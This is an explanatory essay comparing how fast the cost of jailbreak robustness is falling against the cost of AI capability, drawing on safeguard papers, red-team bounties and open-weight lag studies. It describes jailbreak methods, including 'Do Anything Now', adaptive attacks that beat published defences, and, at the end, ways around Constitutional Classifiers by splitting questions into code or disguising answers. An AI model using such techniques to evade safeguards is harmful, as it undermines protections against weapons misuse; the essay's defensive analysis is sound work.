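# Is the cost of jailbreak robustness falling as fast as the cost of capability?

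## What does it mean for robustness or capability to get cheaper?

Large language models are AI systems that produce text and code in response to users' requests. The most capable ones can answer questions about biology, chemistry and computer security well enough to help someone do serious harm. Their developers therefore add safeguards, which are technical measures against misuse, from training the model to refuse certain requests to monitoring accounts. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give help its developer trained or configured it to refuse. Robustness is how well a model and its safeguards keep refusing harmful requests when someone is trying to defeat them.

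Meanwhile, capabilities keep getting cheaper. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK AI Security Institute, the government body that tests leading models, says that once one model has a worrying capability, other developers can reproduce it for less and less money, and it becomes harder to ensure that every model with that capability has decent safeguards. Strong defences on the leading models still gain time. The Institute calls this time an adaptation buffer, the period between when a dangerous capability first appears and when it becomes cheap and widely available.

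What happens after the buffer runs out depends partly on whether the cost of resisting jailbreaks falls as quickly as the cost of capability. If it does, a newcomer who can afford the capability can afford the protection too. (Whether the newcomer would pay for it is another matter.)

### How a model learns to refuse

A developer first trains a model to predict the next word across a very large body of text. The resulting model will continue a harmful document about as readily as a harmless one. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer then shows the model example prompts with target answers and adjusts its parameters to make those answers more probable. If some of the examples pair a harmful prompt with a refusal, the model also learns to refuse, and it doesn't need many of them. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), a paper on models that refuse too much, cites earlier experiments in which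 refusals made up about 5% of the examples, which was often enough to produce safe answers to about 95% of harmful prompts.

Reinforcement learning can follow, in which the model writes its own answers and the developer rewards the good ones. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes how OpenAI does this. Each prompt belongs to a safety category with a written specification of what makes an answer safe or unsafe. An earlier version of the training rewarded the model for refusing correctly. The newer one penalises unsafe answers by severity and otherwise rewards helpfulness, which suits questions whose purpose is unclear. The paper gives the example of a user who asks how much energy it takes to ignite a firework and may or may not be planning a Fourth of July display. OpenAI has also trained models to reason through its written policies before answering. When it presented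 that method, OpenAI conceded that models with extensive safety training still complied with malicious prompts and refused harmless ones.

So it costs little to make a model refuse a plainly worded request. The expense begins when the person asking knows some tricks.

### Narrow and universal jailbreaks

Many of those tricks consist of extra text around the forbidden question. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), a briefing from the Washington think tank CNAS, describes "Do Anything Now", a block of text that early ChatGPT users could add to almost any prompt, whether about hacking or chemical weapons, to get an answer. That jailbreak was universal, meaning that it worked on most harmful requests in a domain, whereas a narrow jailbreak works on only one request or a handful.

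Universal jailbreaks worry developers most, for reasons given in *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the AI company Anthropic. A novice who wants to make a weapon has to get through many steps and cannot check the answers, so they need a method that reliably yields specific detail on nearly every question.

Studies set different thresholds for calling a jailbreak universal. Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic gave their testers ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and looked for a technique that got the model to answer all ten with at least half the detail an unrestricted model would give. The safety research group FAR.AI set its threshold at 75% of the 72 requests in a domain (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026, *AI Security Leaderboard*). A technique that got full answers to eight of Anthropic's ten questions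 would pass a 75% threshold but fail Anthropic's test. A finding of "no universal jailbreak" therefore means little unless the study also states its threshold.

### What surrounds a hosted model

People reach a hosted model only through its developer's or a provider's service, so the operator can stack safeguards. Anthropic lists four kinds for its model Claude Fable 5: access controls, safety training, classifiers and offline monitoring. A classifier is a separate or attached model that reads a conversation and blocks harmful exchanges. In Sharma and colleagues' system, one classifier checks the user's input. Another scores the answer as the model produces each token (a word or piece of a word) and cuts the answer off if the score passes a limit.

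The operator can also repair safeguards after release. When Amazon researchers found a way around Fable 5's safeguards in June 2026, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the technique in over 99% of cases, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic also needs records to investigate jailbreaks. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* describes a rule that the company keep Fable customers' data for 30 days, which it admits hurts customer relations.

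An open-weight model is one whose parameters, or weights, anyone can download, run and change. Most of the safeguards in the stack around a model are not released with its weights.

| Safeguard | Hosted model | Downloaded model |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | Users cannot normally alter it | Comes with the weights, but users can train it away |
| Classifiers | The operator runs them on live traffic | Users can switch them off |
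| Account controls and monitoring | The operator can spot and ban abusers | The developer sees nothing |
| Repairs | Reach every user at once | Old copies stay as they are |

Tamper resistance is the effort needed to undo a safeguard by changing a model's weights. The UK AI Security Institute found that basic techniques cheaply remove refusals, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes fundamental limits to how thoroughly open-weight models can be safeguarded or monitored. The open-weight lag is the time between a capability appearing in the best closed model and in an open-weight one, so it determines how soon this weakness matters for that capability.

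### Measuring a fall in cost

To say how fast something is getting cheaper, fix a target, record the cheapest way to reach it at two dates, and convert the ratio into a yearly factor:

yearly factor = (C1 / C2)^(1/years)

Here C1 is the earlier cost and C2 the later one. Suppose that in January 2024 the cheapest model that scores 80% on an exam costs $8,000 to run on it, and in July 2025 another model reaches the same score for $1,000. The ratio is 8, the gap is 1.5 years, and 8^(1/1.5) = 4. The price of that score fell by a factor of 4 per year, or by half every six months. A factor of 1 would mean no change, and a factor below 1 would mean the price rose. Because the factor is annual, it allows comparison between periods of different lengths.

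Measuring the fall in price is fairly straightforward for capability, since a given exam score represents the same level of capability from year to year. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) used test scores in science, mathematics and programming. For each model, they multiplied the number of tokens it used on the test by the lowest price any provider charged to get the price of running the test. Because they had many models and dates, they replaced the two-point formula with a regression of the logarithm of this price on the score and the date. If b is the yearly slope in natural logarithms, the price of reaching a given score falls by a factor of e^(−b) each year.

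When newer models reason at length and use more tokens, a fall in the price per token exaggerates the saving, so it is better to measure the cost of the whole test. Prices also reflect cheaper chips and thinner profit margins as well as better algorithms. Training compute is a better measure of the resources needed to build models. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) uses it to estimate how much less compute later models needed to reach the same capability.

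Whether capability is getting cheaper or more expensive depends on whether the target is fixed. Gundlach and colleagues found that the price of reaching a given score fell five- to tenfold a year, while the price of running the best model available at the time rose. The ambiguity is worse for robustness, because the people moving the target are trying to defeat the product.

### Why the robustness target moves

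The obvious counterpart to a test score is the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that a given attack gets a model to answer. This rate is calculated in different ways. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) uses the share of evaluated responses that break the rules. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon et al., 2026) describes another common version, which counts a request as answered if any of several attempts succeeds. If each attempt has an independent chance p of success, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^K, so a 1% chance per attempt becomes about 60% over 90 attempts.

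The method of judging whether an attack succeeded matters as much as the number of tries. When Nguyen and colleagues translated harmful requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic, 96.0% of attacks counted as successful when responses were only searched for refusal phrases, but 2.7% did when a language model graded whether the answers were specific and convincing. In 31 of 50 selected responses from one of the three models tested, the model had only translated the request back into English.

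Researchers could settle all that by agreeing on a judge and a number of attempts, but attackers would still learn to get around defences. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and against prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in material that a model reads. The original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of these defences. When the attacks were adapted to each defence, with plenty of computing power, the success rate was above 90% for most of them. Two of the prompt-injection defences let through as little as 1% of a standard set of attacks but more than 95% of the adapted ones.

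Robustness to last year's attacks and robustness to this year's are therefore different targets, and they give different yearly factors. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that in 2025 a developer has to spend $2 million to keep the success rate of all known attacks under 1%. A year later, the same protection against the same attacks costs $500,000, a factor of 4. But attackers have found new methods, and keeping the rate under 1% against the old and new attacks together costs $1.6 million, a factor of 1.25. If it cost $2.5 million instead, the factor would be 0.8, and robustness to current attacks would have become more expensive even though robustness to the 2025 attacks had become four times cheaper.

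Attackers keep using old attacks as they find new ones, so an up-to-date list of attacks includes everything on the older list. The cheapest defence against the longer list therefore costs at least as much as the cheapest defence against the shorter one. This means that testing against a fixed set of attacks can understate the current cost of robustness but not overstate it.

Frozen sets of attacks are still useful because anyone could track what it costs to meet a fixed version. Timm and colleagues publish theirs as a numbered standard, Version 1.0, with 67 building blocks for attacks. It leaves out methods that adapt to a particular model's responses, and FAR.AI plans to revise it as attacks improve.

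Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, doubt that researchers can track progress on jailbreak robustness at all. In earlier work on fooling image classifiers, the attacker could change each pixel only slightly, but an attacker facing a language model can type anything. "Harmful" also has no formal definition, and companies update hosted models without notice, so a later test may be of a different system. Rando and colleagues acknowledge the view that newer models are harder to attack than their predecessors, and grant that this may be true of the average attack. They doubt that it is true of the worst case, which is what a determined attacker looks for. That seems a good reason to attach a date and a list of attacks to every robustness figure, but not to give up on measuring.

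A jailbreak can become less severe as other tools improve, which helps the defender. Anthropic's draft severity scale rates a jailbreak by what it gives an attacker beyond the tools already available. A jailbreak that led a model to the Log4Shell software flaw would have rated as serious in December 2021, before anyone else could find it, but would rate zero today because every scanner detects the flaw.

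### Whose cost?

The defender's cost is what a developer spends on compute, training data, staff and running classifiers to reach and maintain a stated level of robustness. This is the cost to compare with the falling cost of capability. The attacker's cost is the money, compute or hours someone spends to find a working jailbreak. Outsiders can observe the attacker's cost more easily, so it often serves as a proxy for the defender's.

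Timm and colleagues estimate the attacker's cost in dollars, roughly by multiplying the price per attempt by the number of candidate jailbreaks tried before one works and the number of attempts per candidate. They assume the attacker tries each candidate on eight requests, drops it if fewer than half succeed, and runs the rest on about a hundred requests to confirm that they meet the 75% threshold. Where they found no universal jailbreak, they report a lower bound, with 95% confidence, on the cost of finding one by this method, if one exists. The estimate also assumes that the attacker already has FAR.AI's tools.

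The price per attempt in that formula comes from what the provider charges for tokens. If a provider halves its prices, the estimated cost of breaking its model also halves, even if its safeguards haven't changed. Cheaper capability can therefore make robustness look worse in dollars, so hours of expert work or number of attempts are often better units for measuring it.

False refusals, in which a safeguard blocks a harmless request, are a third cost, and ordinary users bear it. A developer can make a model more robust by accepting more false refusals instead of spending more money. Rando and colleagues point out that a model that refuses everything is perfectly safe and useless. Anthropic deliberately sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably benign. It made this "safety margin" larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model, and the classifier it added after the Amazon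 report flags even more routine coding work.

The same tradeoff complicates the Constitutional Classifiers results. The prototype that withstood an estimated 3,000 hours of human attack refused far more often than later versions did. The often-quoted 0.38 percentage point increase in refusals comes from a later system, which Sharma and colleagues tested with automated attacks, so the two figures should not be read as the robustness and added refusals of a single system.

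If equally skilled and equipped attackers need more time or money to break a newer model than an older one, the newer model is more robust, but robustness has not necessarily become cheaper. The UK AI Security Institute needed 10 minutes of expert time to break one model's safeguards against biological misuse and over 7 hours for another released six months later, but it attributes the strength of safeguards mostly to the effort and resources that companies put in. Anthropic doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on safeguards in the month before it launched Fable 5. If a developer spends five times as much and its model becomes four times as hard to break, the model is more robust, but we can't tell from those two numbers whether the old level of protection now costs less. To find out, we would need to compare what the developer spent at two dates to get the same resistance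 to the attacks current at each date, with no more false refusals at the second date than at the first.

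## How fast is the cost of a given capability falling?

Researchers studying capability fix a level of performance and track the compute needed to train a model to that level, or the price of running one. They also track how many months pass before an open-weight model reaches the level, and before a model that fits on a home graphics card does. Robustness lacks a comparison of this kind. The best estimates are that compute and prices for a given capability fall by a factor of about five to ten a year, though these are very uncertain. Open-weight models usually catch up within two to ten months. These figures apply only to levels that some model has already reached, and reaching a new level has generally become more expensive.

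### Training compute

The sixfold estimate for training compute comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, by Anson Ho and colleagues at Google DeepMind and Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI. No single test is useful for long, because early models get almost everything wrong and later ones get almost everything right, so Ho and colleagues combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests. They gave each model one number for capability and each test one number for difficulty, and assumed that a model's score rises along an S-shaped curve as its capability increases relative to the test's difficulty. They then fitted these numbers to all the scores together, which put every model on one scale. The original GPT-4, from March 2023, is at 1.60 on this scale and GPT-5 is at 2.65.

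They then related capability, C, to training compute, F, which they count in arithmetic operations:

C = k ln F + b

Here k is how much capability a model gains from extra compute, and b is the quality of its algorithms. Estimating k requires models that differ in compute but not in method. The estimate therefore uses three generations of Meta's Llama, each trained at several sizes with one recipe, and the average k was 0.168. Fixing k at that value gives b for the other models, and among the most capable ones b rose by 0.297 a year. If capability C stays the same, that rise lets ln F fall by 0.297 / 0.168, or about 1.77. The compute F needed for a given capability therefore falls by a factor of e^1.77, or roughly 6, each year.

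The least certain number here is k. The first two Llama generations imply yearly factors of about 5 and 4, while Llama 3.1 implies about 20, and Ho and colleagues don't know why. Across the three families, the uncertainty range is 1 (no progress) to 50. When they followed the models with the best algorithms instead of the most capable models, the central estimate rose to 9, with a range of 3 to 40. Sixfold is a sensible middle figure, but these data don't rule out threefold or tenfold.

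The equation also assumes that better algorithms save the same proportion of compute at every scale, but many don't. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an example with made-up numbers. Mixture of experts, a design in which only part of the model processes each token, might make training 1.1 times as efficient at 10^20 operations but 4 times as efficient at 10^25.

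A developer who matches last year's leading model with a sixth of the compute is working at a smaller scale than last year's leader did, so some of the new techniques will help a little less than they do at the frontier. The difference should be slight over one year. But over five years, a sixfold annual fall compounds to nearly 8,000-fold, and it would be rash to expect that matching a model trained with 10^25 operations in 2023 will take only 10^21 in 2028. Davidson similarly argues that the distortion in AI companies' own figures is small, because they probably measure their progress every few months, at close to their current scale.

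In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, an Anthropic disclosure, Kaplan (2026) attributes most of the recent growth in capability to algorithmic progress. He reports that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used less than 10^26 operations. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a forum post about the disclosure, notes that this figure includes reinforcement learning as well as the initial training. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10^25 operations, so most of these Claude models used less than five times GPT-4's compute three years later. A reply to the post points out that Kaplan's claim covers only "most" of the models, so the largest, such as Mythos and Fable, could have used more.

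Kaplan adds that outsiders have usually overestimated Anthropic's training compute. Ho and colleagues' method relies on outside estimates of this kind. If outsiders have also overestimated other companies' compute, and by more for newer models, the compute needed for a given capability has been falling faster than sixfold a year.

Kaplan's article is mainly about another possible measure, pretraining loss, which tracks how well a model compresses text before any reinforcement learning. A fixed loss is a precise target, but it leaves out whatever reinforcement learning adds, including much of a model's skill at science and coding. If a developer found a cheaper way to teach those skills, the cost of reaching that loss would not reflect it.

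Comparing just two models is a poor substitute for a regression. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the May 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1 score 142.0 and 142.2 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which uses a rescaled version of Ho and colleagues' method. Epoch estimates that training took 3.3 × 10^25 operations for the Claude model and 4.0 × 10^24 for the DeepSeek one. That is an eightfold reduction in three months, equivalent to a factor of several thousand per year. Progress that fast is a less likely explanation than differences in methods and priorities between two companies working at about the same time, combined with outside estimates of compute that can be well off.

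### The price of running a model

Estimates of how fast the cost of running a model is falling vary even more. Epoch AI tracked the lowest price per million tokens of any model that reached chosen scores on six benchmarks, and found that these prices fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year. The price of matching GPT-4 on a set of PhD-level science questions fell 40-fold a year.

Much of that spread comes from annualizing falls measured over short periods. One of the slowest falls was in the price of matching a June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo on a programming test. It went from $3.25 per million tokens in June 2023 to $0.12 in December 2024, when Microsoft released a small model called Phi 4. That is a 27-fold fall in 18 months, or 9-fold a year. Matching GPT-4o on the science questions cost $7.50 in May 2024 and $0.12 seven months later, again with Phi 4. That 62-fold fall is a bit more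 than twice the first, but extrapolating it to a full year gives 1,200-fold. Epoch fits a trend line through the prices in between, which lowers the annual rate to about 900-fold. The largest total fall in Epoch's data, for matching GPT-3 on a general knowledge test, was also about 900-fold, but it took almost three years.

Epoch warned that the steepest falls came in the last year of its data, which end in February 2025, and might not continue. Those falls do seem to have been unusual. Gundlach and colleagues estimate a five- to tenfold fall per year between April 2024 and November 2025. They think their estimate is lower than Epoch's partly because it leaves out the first, fastest years of the market. They also had many more models for each test and priced whole tests instead of tokens. Jean-Stanislas Denain of Epoch has since given the same range, according to *AI Inference Costs Drop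 5-10x Every Year* (2026), a summary of his argument on the blog gu-log.

The rate also depends on the difficulty of the task. On the science questions, Gundlach and colleagues found that the price of a score in the top band fell 31-fold a year, compared with only 1.7-fold in the bottom band. They suggest that different technical or economic forces may affect the most capable models. Prices may also have had less room to fall in the bottom band, where small models were already cheap. The faster rate is probably more relevant to dangerous capabilities, which tend to appear first near the frontier, though a single band of scores is thin evidence.

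The estimate also depends on which models are counted. Gundlach and colleagues' main estimate includes only models that no earlier model had beaten on both price and score. When they included every model, the yearly factor was almost half as large. The higher figure is the right one here because someone looking for the cheapest way to get a capability would choose from the first group.

Prices within a product tier fall more slowly than the price of a given capability, but the customer also gets a better model over time. In *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, Du (2026) calculated that prices halve every 1.10 years for economy models and every 1.55 years for mid-range ones, or fall by factors of 1.9 and 1.6 a year. Flagship prices showed almost no steady trend, because reasoning models cost on average 31.5 times as much as others.

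### How far behind are open-weight models?

The open-weight lag is a better guide than falling access prices to when newcomers can have a model of their own. It measures how long it takes somebody outside the leading closed labs to match a capability and publish the model, whereas access prices only cover the use of somebody else's model.

Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models lagged by an average of four months from January to May 2026, or 8 points on its index, which is about the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Its earlier estimate was three months and 7 points. This increase is too small to show that open-weight models are falling further behind.

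Raschka (2026) uses a simpler method in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*. He counts the days from when a publicly available closed model first scored at least as high as the open-weight model on a common index to when the open-weight model's weights became public. When the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, came out on November 4, 2026, the lag was 64 days. By December 3 it was 93 days, because 29 more days had passed and the model had not changed. Amazon Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 175 days behind at its release on December 1.

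An average taken on release days therefore makes open-weight models look closer to closed models than they are on most other days. Raschka notes that it also leaves out the time a developer has a closed model in-house before release. His earlier figures include 71 days for Llama 3.1 405B, 130 for DeepSeek-R1 and 95 for Kimi K3, so the lag at release has varied between two and six months since 2024 without an obvious trend.

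The lag between open and closed models can be hard to interpret in months when the frontier is moving quickly. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) converts it into the length of task a model can handle, using data from METR, a research group that measures tasks by how long they take people. Mozilla found a lag of 4.4 months. The task length for closed models was doubling every 5.5 months, so the best closed model could handle tasks 2^(4.4/5.5), or 1.74, times as long as the best open one could. A developer four months behind is missing a good deal of capability, but still has a model that would have been the best in the world four months earlier.

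Public benchmarks may overstate the capability of open-weight models. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds a lag of four to six months on those with public questions and eight to ten months on those with private questions. A developer can tune a model to a public test, deliberately or not, and a company trying to catch up has a strong incentive to do well on widely reported tests.

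The lag in computer security matters more to this subject than the lag in general ability. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measures it with its own tests. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* gives a lag of four to seven months for two models from 2026, compared with six to ten months for models from January to September 2025. On 70 short tasks, from reverse engineering to finding flaws in websites, the Chinese model GLM-5.2 matched closed models from four months earlier. In "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which came out almost seven months earlier.

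AISI gives less weight to the simulated attacks because it has only a few of them. It also made no special effort to get the best out of the open models, so it may have slightly underrated them.

It isn't clear that the security lag has kept shrinking. In *Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months*, Barry applied Epoch's indexing method to security tests in October 2026. He found that GLM-5.3, then the best open-weight model on that index, matched the score that the best closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. The tests differ from AISI's, so the higher figure doesn't prove that the lag has grown.

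### From $12.50 to 28 cents

AISI also compared what the models cost to use, at the developers' advertised prices. Its per-task figures cover only tasks that both models in a pair solved every time.

| Comparison | Closed model | Open-weight model | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, per task | $12.50 | $0.28 | 45 |
| Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2, per task | $15.17 | $6.12 | 2.5 |
| Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, 100 million tokens | $85 | $1.19 | 71 |
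| Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2, 100 million tokens | $85 | $46 | 1.8 |

DeepSeek V4-Pro came out five months after Opus 4.5 and did the same tasks for a 45th of the price. Its advantage per token was larger still, at 71-fold, so it probably used about 60% more tokens on each task. GLM-5.2 seems to have used about a quarter fewer than Opus 4.6. (Both inferences assume a similar mix of input and output tokens in the short tasks and the long runs.)

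Converting the 45-fold saving, measured over five months, into a yearly factor would be a mistake. It would give about 9,000, while the other pair, four months apart, gives about 15. The calculation from the previous section requires the cheapest way to reach a level at each date, and Opus 4.5 was an expensive general-purpose model that may never have been the cheapest way to do these tasks. The saving also applies to only part of what Opus 4.5 could do, because these were tasks that V4-Pro had mastered. On the long simulated attack, V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model that was seven months older and behind the frontier in security even when it was new.

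A list price also differs from a cost. It includes the seller's profit and whatever research spending the seller hopes to recover, but a company that wants customers can set it below what the computing costs. AISI ran the open models through other providers and cautions that real compute costs may vary.

Someone who runs downloaded weights avoids the seller's margin but pays for idle machines. Suppose a rented server costs $20 an hour and can produce 20 million tokens in that time. At full load, the cost is $1 per million tokens. A user who keeps it busy a tenth of the time pays $10 per million, which could easily be more than the seller's list price.

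Failed attempts also add to the cost. If each attempt costs $0.28 and one in ten succeeds, a success costs $2.80 on average, plus the cost of checking which attempts succeeded. AISI's comparison avoids this problem because it includes only tasks that both models always solved, but this leaves out the hard tasks.

### Running it at home

To run a downloaded model, a user needs enough memory to hold its weights. In a common compressed format, each billion parameters takes up about half a gigabyte. Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, has 235 billion parameters, so it would need almost 120 gigabytes. A top consumer graphics card has 24 to 32 gigabytes, which is enough for a model with 30 billion parameters.

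Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an August 2025 finding that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match the performance of frontier models within a year or less. At the time, the best open-weight models of any size were about three months behind the frontier. A capability might therefore appear in a downloadable model about three months after it appears in a closed one, and reach a home computer up to nine months after that. The one-year estimate is more than a year old and depends on benchmark scores. If small models do worse on private tests than on public ones, the real delay is longer.

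Renting computing power removes most of this barrier. A home computer still matters because its owner doesn't need a provider's permission and can keep making attempts for as long as they are willing to and can pay for the electricity.

### Why it gets cheaper

Gundlach and colleagues used open-weight models to separate the effect of competition from other causes of falling prices. Several companies can host the same open-weight model, so none of them can charge much more than it costs to run, whereas the seller of a closed model can cut a large profit margin without any technical progress. The researchers divided the fall in open-weight prices by the fall in hardware prices, which left a factor of about 3 a year that they attribute to better algorithms. If the total fall is five- to tenfold a year, cheaper hardware and thinner margins together account for the remaining factor of roughly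 1.7 to 3.3.

"Algorithms" in that calculation is a broad category that includes better training data and mixture of experts. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B, a mixture-of-experts model, uses only 22 billion of its 235 billion parameters at a time, which makes it cheaper to run.

Developers can also make a model cheaper to run by spending more on its training. Epoch found that the amount of training data per active parameter in open-weight models has grown 3.1-fold a year since 2022. Recent models had 20 times as much as the Chinchilla scaling laws, a 2022 analysis, recommend for getting the most from a training budget. The extra data makes training less efficient but produces a smaller model that is as good as a larger one and cheaper for every user. Some of the fall in running prices therefore comes from higher spending on training, so multiplying the training factor by the running factor would be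 wrong.

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of a stronger one, the teacher. The student's developer sends the teacher a large set of questions and collects its answers, often including the reasoning steps. The developer discards answers that fail a check, then fine-tunes the student to produce the rest. The teacher's developer may have needed long and expensive reinforcement learning to find good ways of solving the problems, but the student gets worked examples of those methods. At a hypothetical price of $20 per million tokens, half a million answers of 4,000 tokens each would cost $40,000.

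Ho and colleagues left distilled models out of their estimate because the compute for a student model's final training run doesn't include the compute used to train its teacher. That makes sense for measuring algorithmic progress. But a newcomer pays only for the teacher's answers, not for its training, so it may be able to match an existing model for much less than the sixfold trend implies. Gundlach and colleagues suggest distillation as one possible reason why prices fall fastest for the most capable models. Neither paper measures how much distillation saves, which makes any estimate of the cost of catching up very uncertain.

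The method has an obvious limit, since a developer that wants to go beyond every existing model has no teacher that can show it how. The student also learns mainly what the questions cover. (Whether it picks up the teacher's refusals along with the teacher's skills is a separate matter.)

### Old frontiers and new ones

On Ho and colleagues' scale, the best models gained 0.55 units of capability a year. Better algorithms supplied 0.297 of that, so the other 0.253 had to come from more compute. With k at 0.168, that requires ln F to rise by about 1.5, which means 4.5 times as much compute each year. By the same figures, matching the previous year's capability took only a sixth of the compute. Anthropic's disclosure suggests that its own training runs have recently grown more slowly than 4.5 times a year.

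Running costs show the same split. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the price of running frontier models on a test rises between 3-fold and 18-fold a year. On the science questions, about half of the improvement over time coincided with higher spending on running the models. OpenAI spent around $3,000 per task to run its o3 model at a high setting on ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles.

Interconnects, a newsletter on open models, describes the result as "perpetual catch-up", in which costs drop steeply once an open model can do a task, while the best closed models keep making more valuable tasks possible. An expensive model and a cheaper one that matches it can be on sale at the same time, and the cost of each capability starts to fall only after someone has paid to reach it.

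The time open-weight models take to match a particular jump can differ a lot from the average lag. In April 2026 two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in security skills that AISI had seen. AISI warned that its estimated lag of four to seven months did not predict when open-weight models would repeat those jumps. In July AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K3. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* reports that Kimi K3 completed the whole 32-step network attack in one of ten attempts, which no open-weight model in AISI's earlier tests had managed. The two best closed models completed it in six and seven attempts out of ten.

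The gap was wider on a test built from 41 real flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine. The leading closed models achieved the most severe outcome, running code of their choosing, in 20 cases on average, while Kimi K3 never did. No open-weight model had yet shown this skill on the test, so a defender who applied the average lag to it would have had no data to support the estimate. Three months later, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned public security fixes for the Firefox browser that had not yet reached users into working one-click attacks on six releases, for roughly $1,000 each.

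## What does it cost to run strong safeguards on a hosted model?

Anthropic has published the clearest case of the cost of robustness falling. Between January 2025 and January 2026, the compute needed to run its classifiers against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse fell about 29-fold, and the people it paid to attack the classifiers did not find them any easier to break. The price of a given capability falls only five- to tenfold a year, so by this measure robustness is getting cheaper faster. But the measure leaves out staff and training, it covers only one company's defences in one field, and the largest part of the saving came from a design change that Anthropic can't repeat. Its most capable models have also been refusing more harmless requests, which compute figures don't include.

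### From written rules to a classifier

The simplest way to guard a model is to have a second model read every conversation, with instructions on what to flag. This can double the cost of the service if the second model is about as capable as the first (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Google DeepMind, 2026). For Constitutional Classifiers, Sharma and colleagues instead trained models for this one task, which allows the second model to be smaller. The training requires many labelled examples of dangerous and harmless conversations, which they had language models write.

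The researchers start from a "constitution", a list of rules in ordinary language. In the version for chemical weapons, the harmful list covers acquiring, producing and weaponising the most tightly controlled chemicals. The harmless list includes school chemistry, cleaning products and subjects unrelated to chemistry, such as gardening. A model with no refusal training writes requests in each category and answers them, and another model filters out any accidental refusals. The researchers produce more examples by translating them, paraphrasing them and rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks. When a new threat appears, they can edit the rules and generate new examples without waiting for people to collect and label data.

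Adding examples based on the harmless list also improved the classifier's robustness by over 40%. This is probably because a classifier trained on few innocent chemistry questions gives them high scores, so the developer has to raise the threshold for blocking, which lets real attacks through as well.

The researchers use all these examples to train the system's input and output classifiers. While the model is still writing an answer, the output classifier estimates how likely the complete answer is to be harmful. In a test on 10,000 answers to attacks, 1.17% were cut off too late to prevent a leak of information.

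### The 2025 system

Anthropic first invited people to attack a prototype, and 183 active participants spent two months on it for bounties of up to $15,000. Sharma and colleagues' central estimate of the total effort is 4,720 hours, and the commonly quoted "over 3,000 hours" is the low end of their range. None of the 113 reports contained a jailbreak that got all ten questions answered in at least half the detail an unrestricted model would give, though nine got answers to more than six. But the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, which would have made it very hard to sell.

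On a sample of the testers' prompts, a model with no safety training gave a harmful answer 16% of the time. The rate was low even without safeguards, probably because testers had often changed the meaning of the question to get past the classifiers. Safety training lowered the rate only to 14%. Adding the input classifier lowered it to 2%, and using both classifiers lowered it to 0.5%. Most of the protection against these attacks therefore came from the classifiers.

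A later version that was practical to run covered only chemical weapons and used classifiers built from Claude 3.5 Haiku to guard Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a larger model. According to Sharma and colleagues, it cut the success rate of 10,000 machine-generated attacks from 86% to 4.4%. It raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 real conversations, or about 19 conversations, which is too few to distinguish from chance. When the researchers applied the same methods to the prototype's wider set of rules, the false-positive rate was about 1.74%, so covering more subjects seems to increase refusals.

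The version for chemical weapons also added 23.7% to the cost of inference (running the model to answer requests). The researchers calculated this from Anthropic's list prices and did not measure it on working servers. They took 1,000 real exchanges, which averaged 19,323 input tokens and 607 output tokens, and priced the tokens that each model would process. Because the input classifier had to process the whole prompt, prompts made up about 97% of the tokens the classifiers processed. The easiest way to save money was therefore to screen prompts with a cheaper method.

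The safeguards looked less robust in a week-long public demo in February 2025, which also covered chemical weapons. The 339 people who got past at least one of its eight questions spent about 3,700 hours on it between them. Nobody got through all eight in the first five days, but then four people did. Anthropic paid them $55,000 in total, though it judged only one of their jailbreaks to be universal. It called another borderline, because the attacker had to supply parts of the last answer and rework the prompt for some other questions. The test favoured the attackers, since they got feedback from an automatic grader and Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged all week.

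### Judging the whole exchange

A year after the first paper, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (lead authors Hoagy Cunningham and Jerry Wei, with Sharma and colleagues, 2026) described a successor and two ways around the old design. An attacker could scatter fragments of a forbidden question through a piece of computer code and ask the model to reassemble them. Or the attacker could have the model disguise its answer, for example by calling chemical reagents "food flavorings", so that it looked innocent to an output classifier that hadn't seen the prompt.

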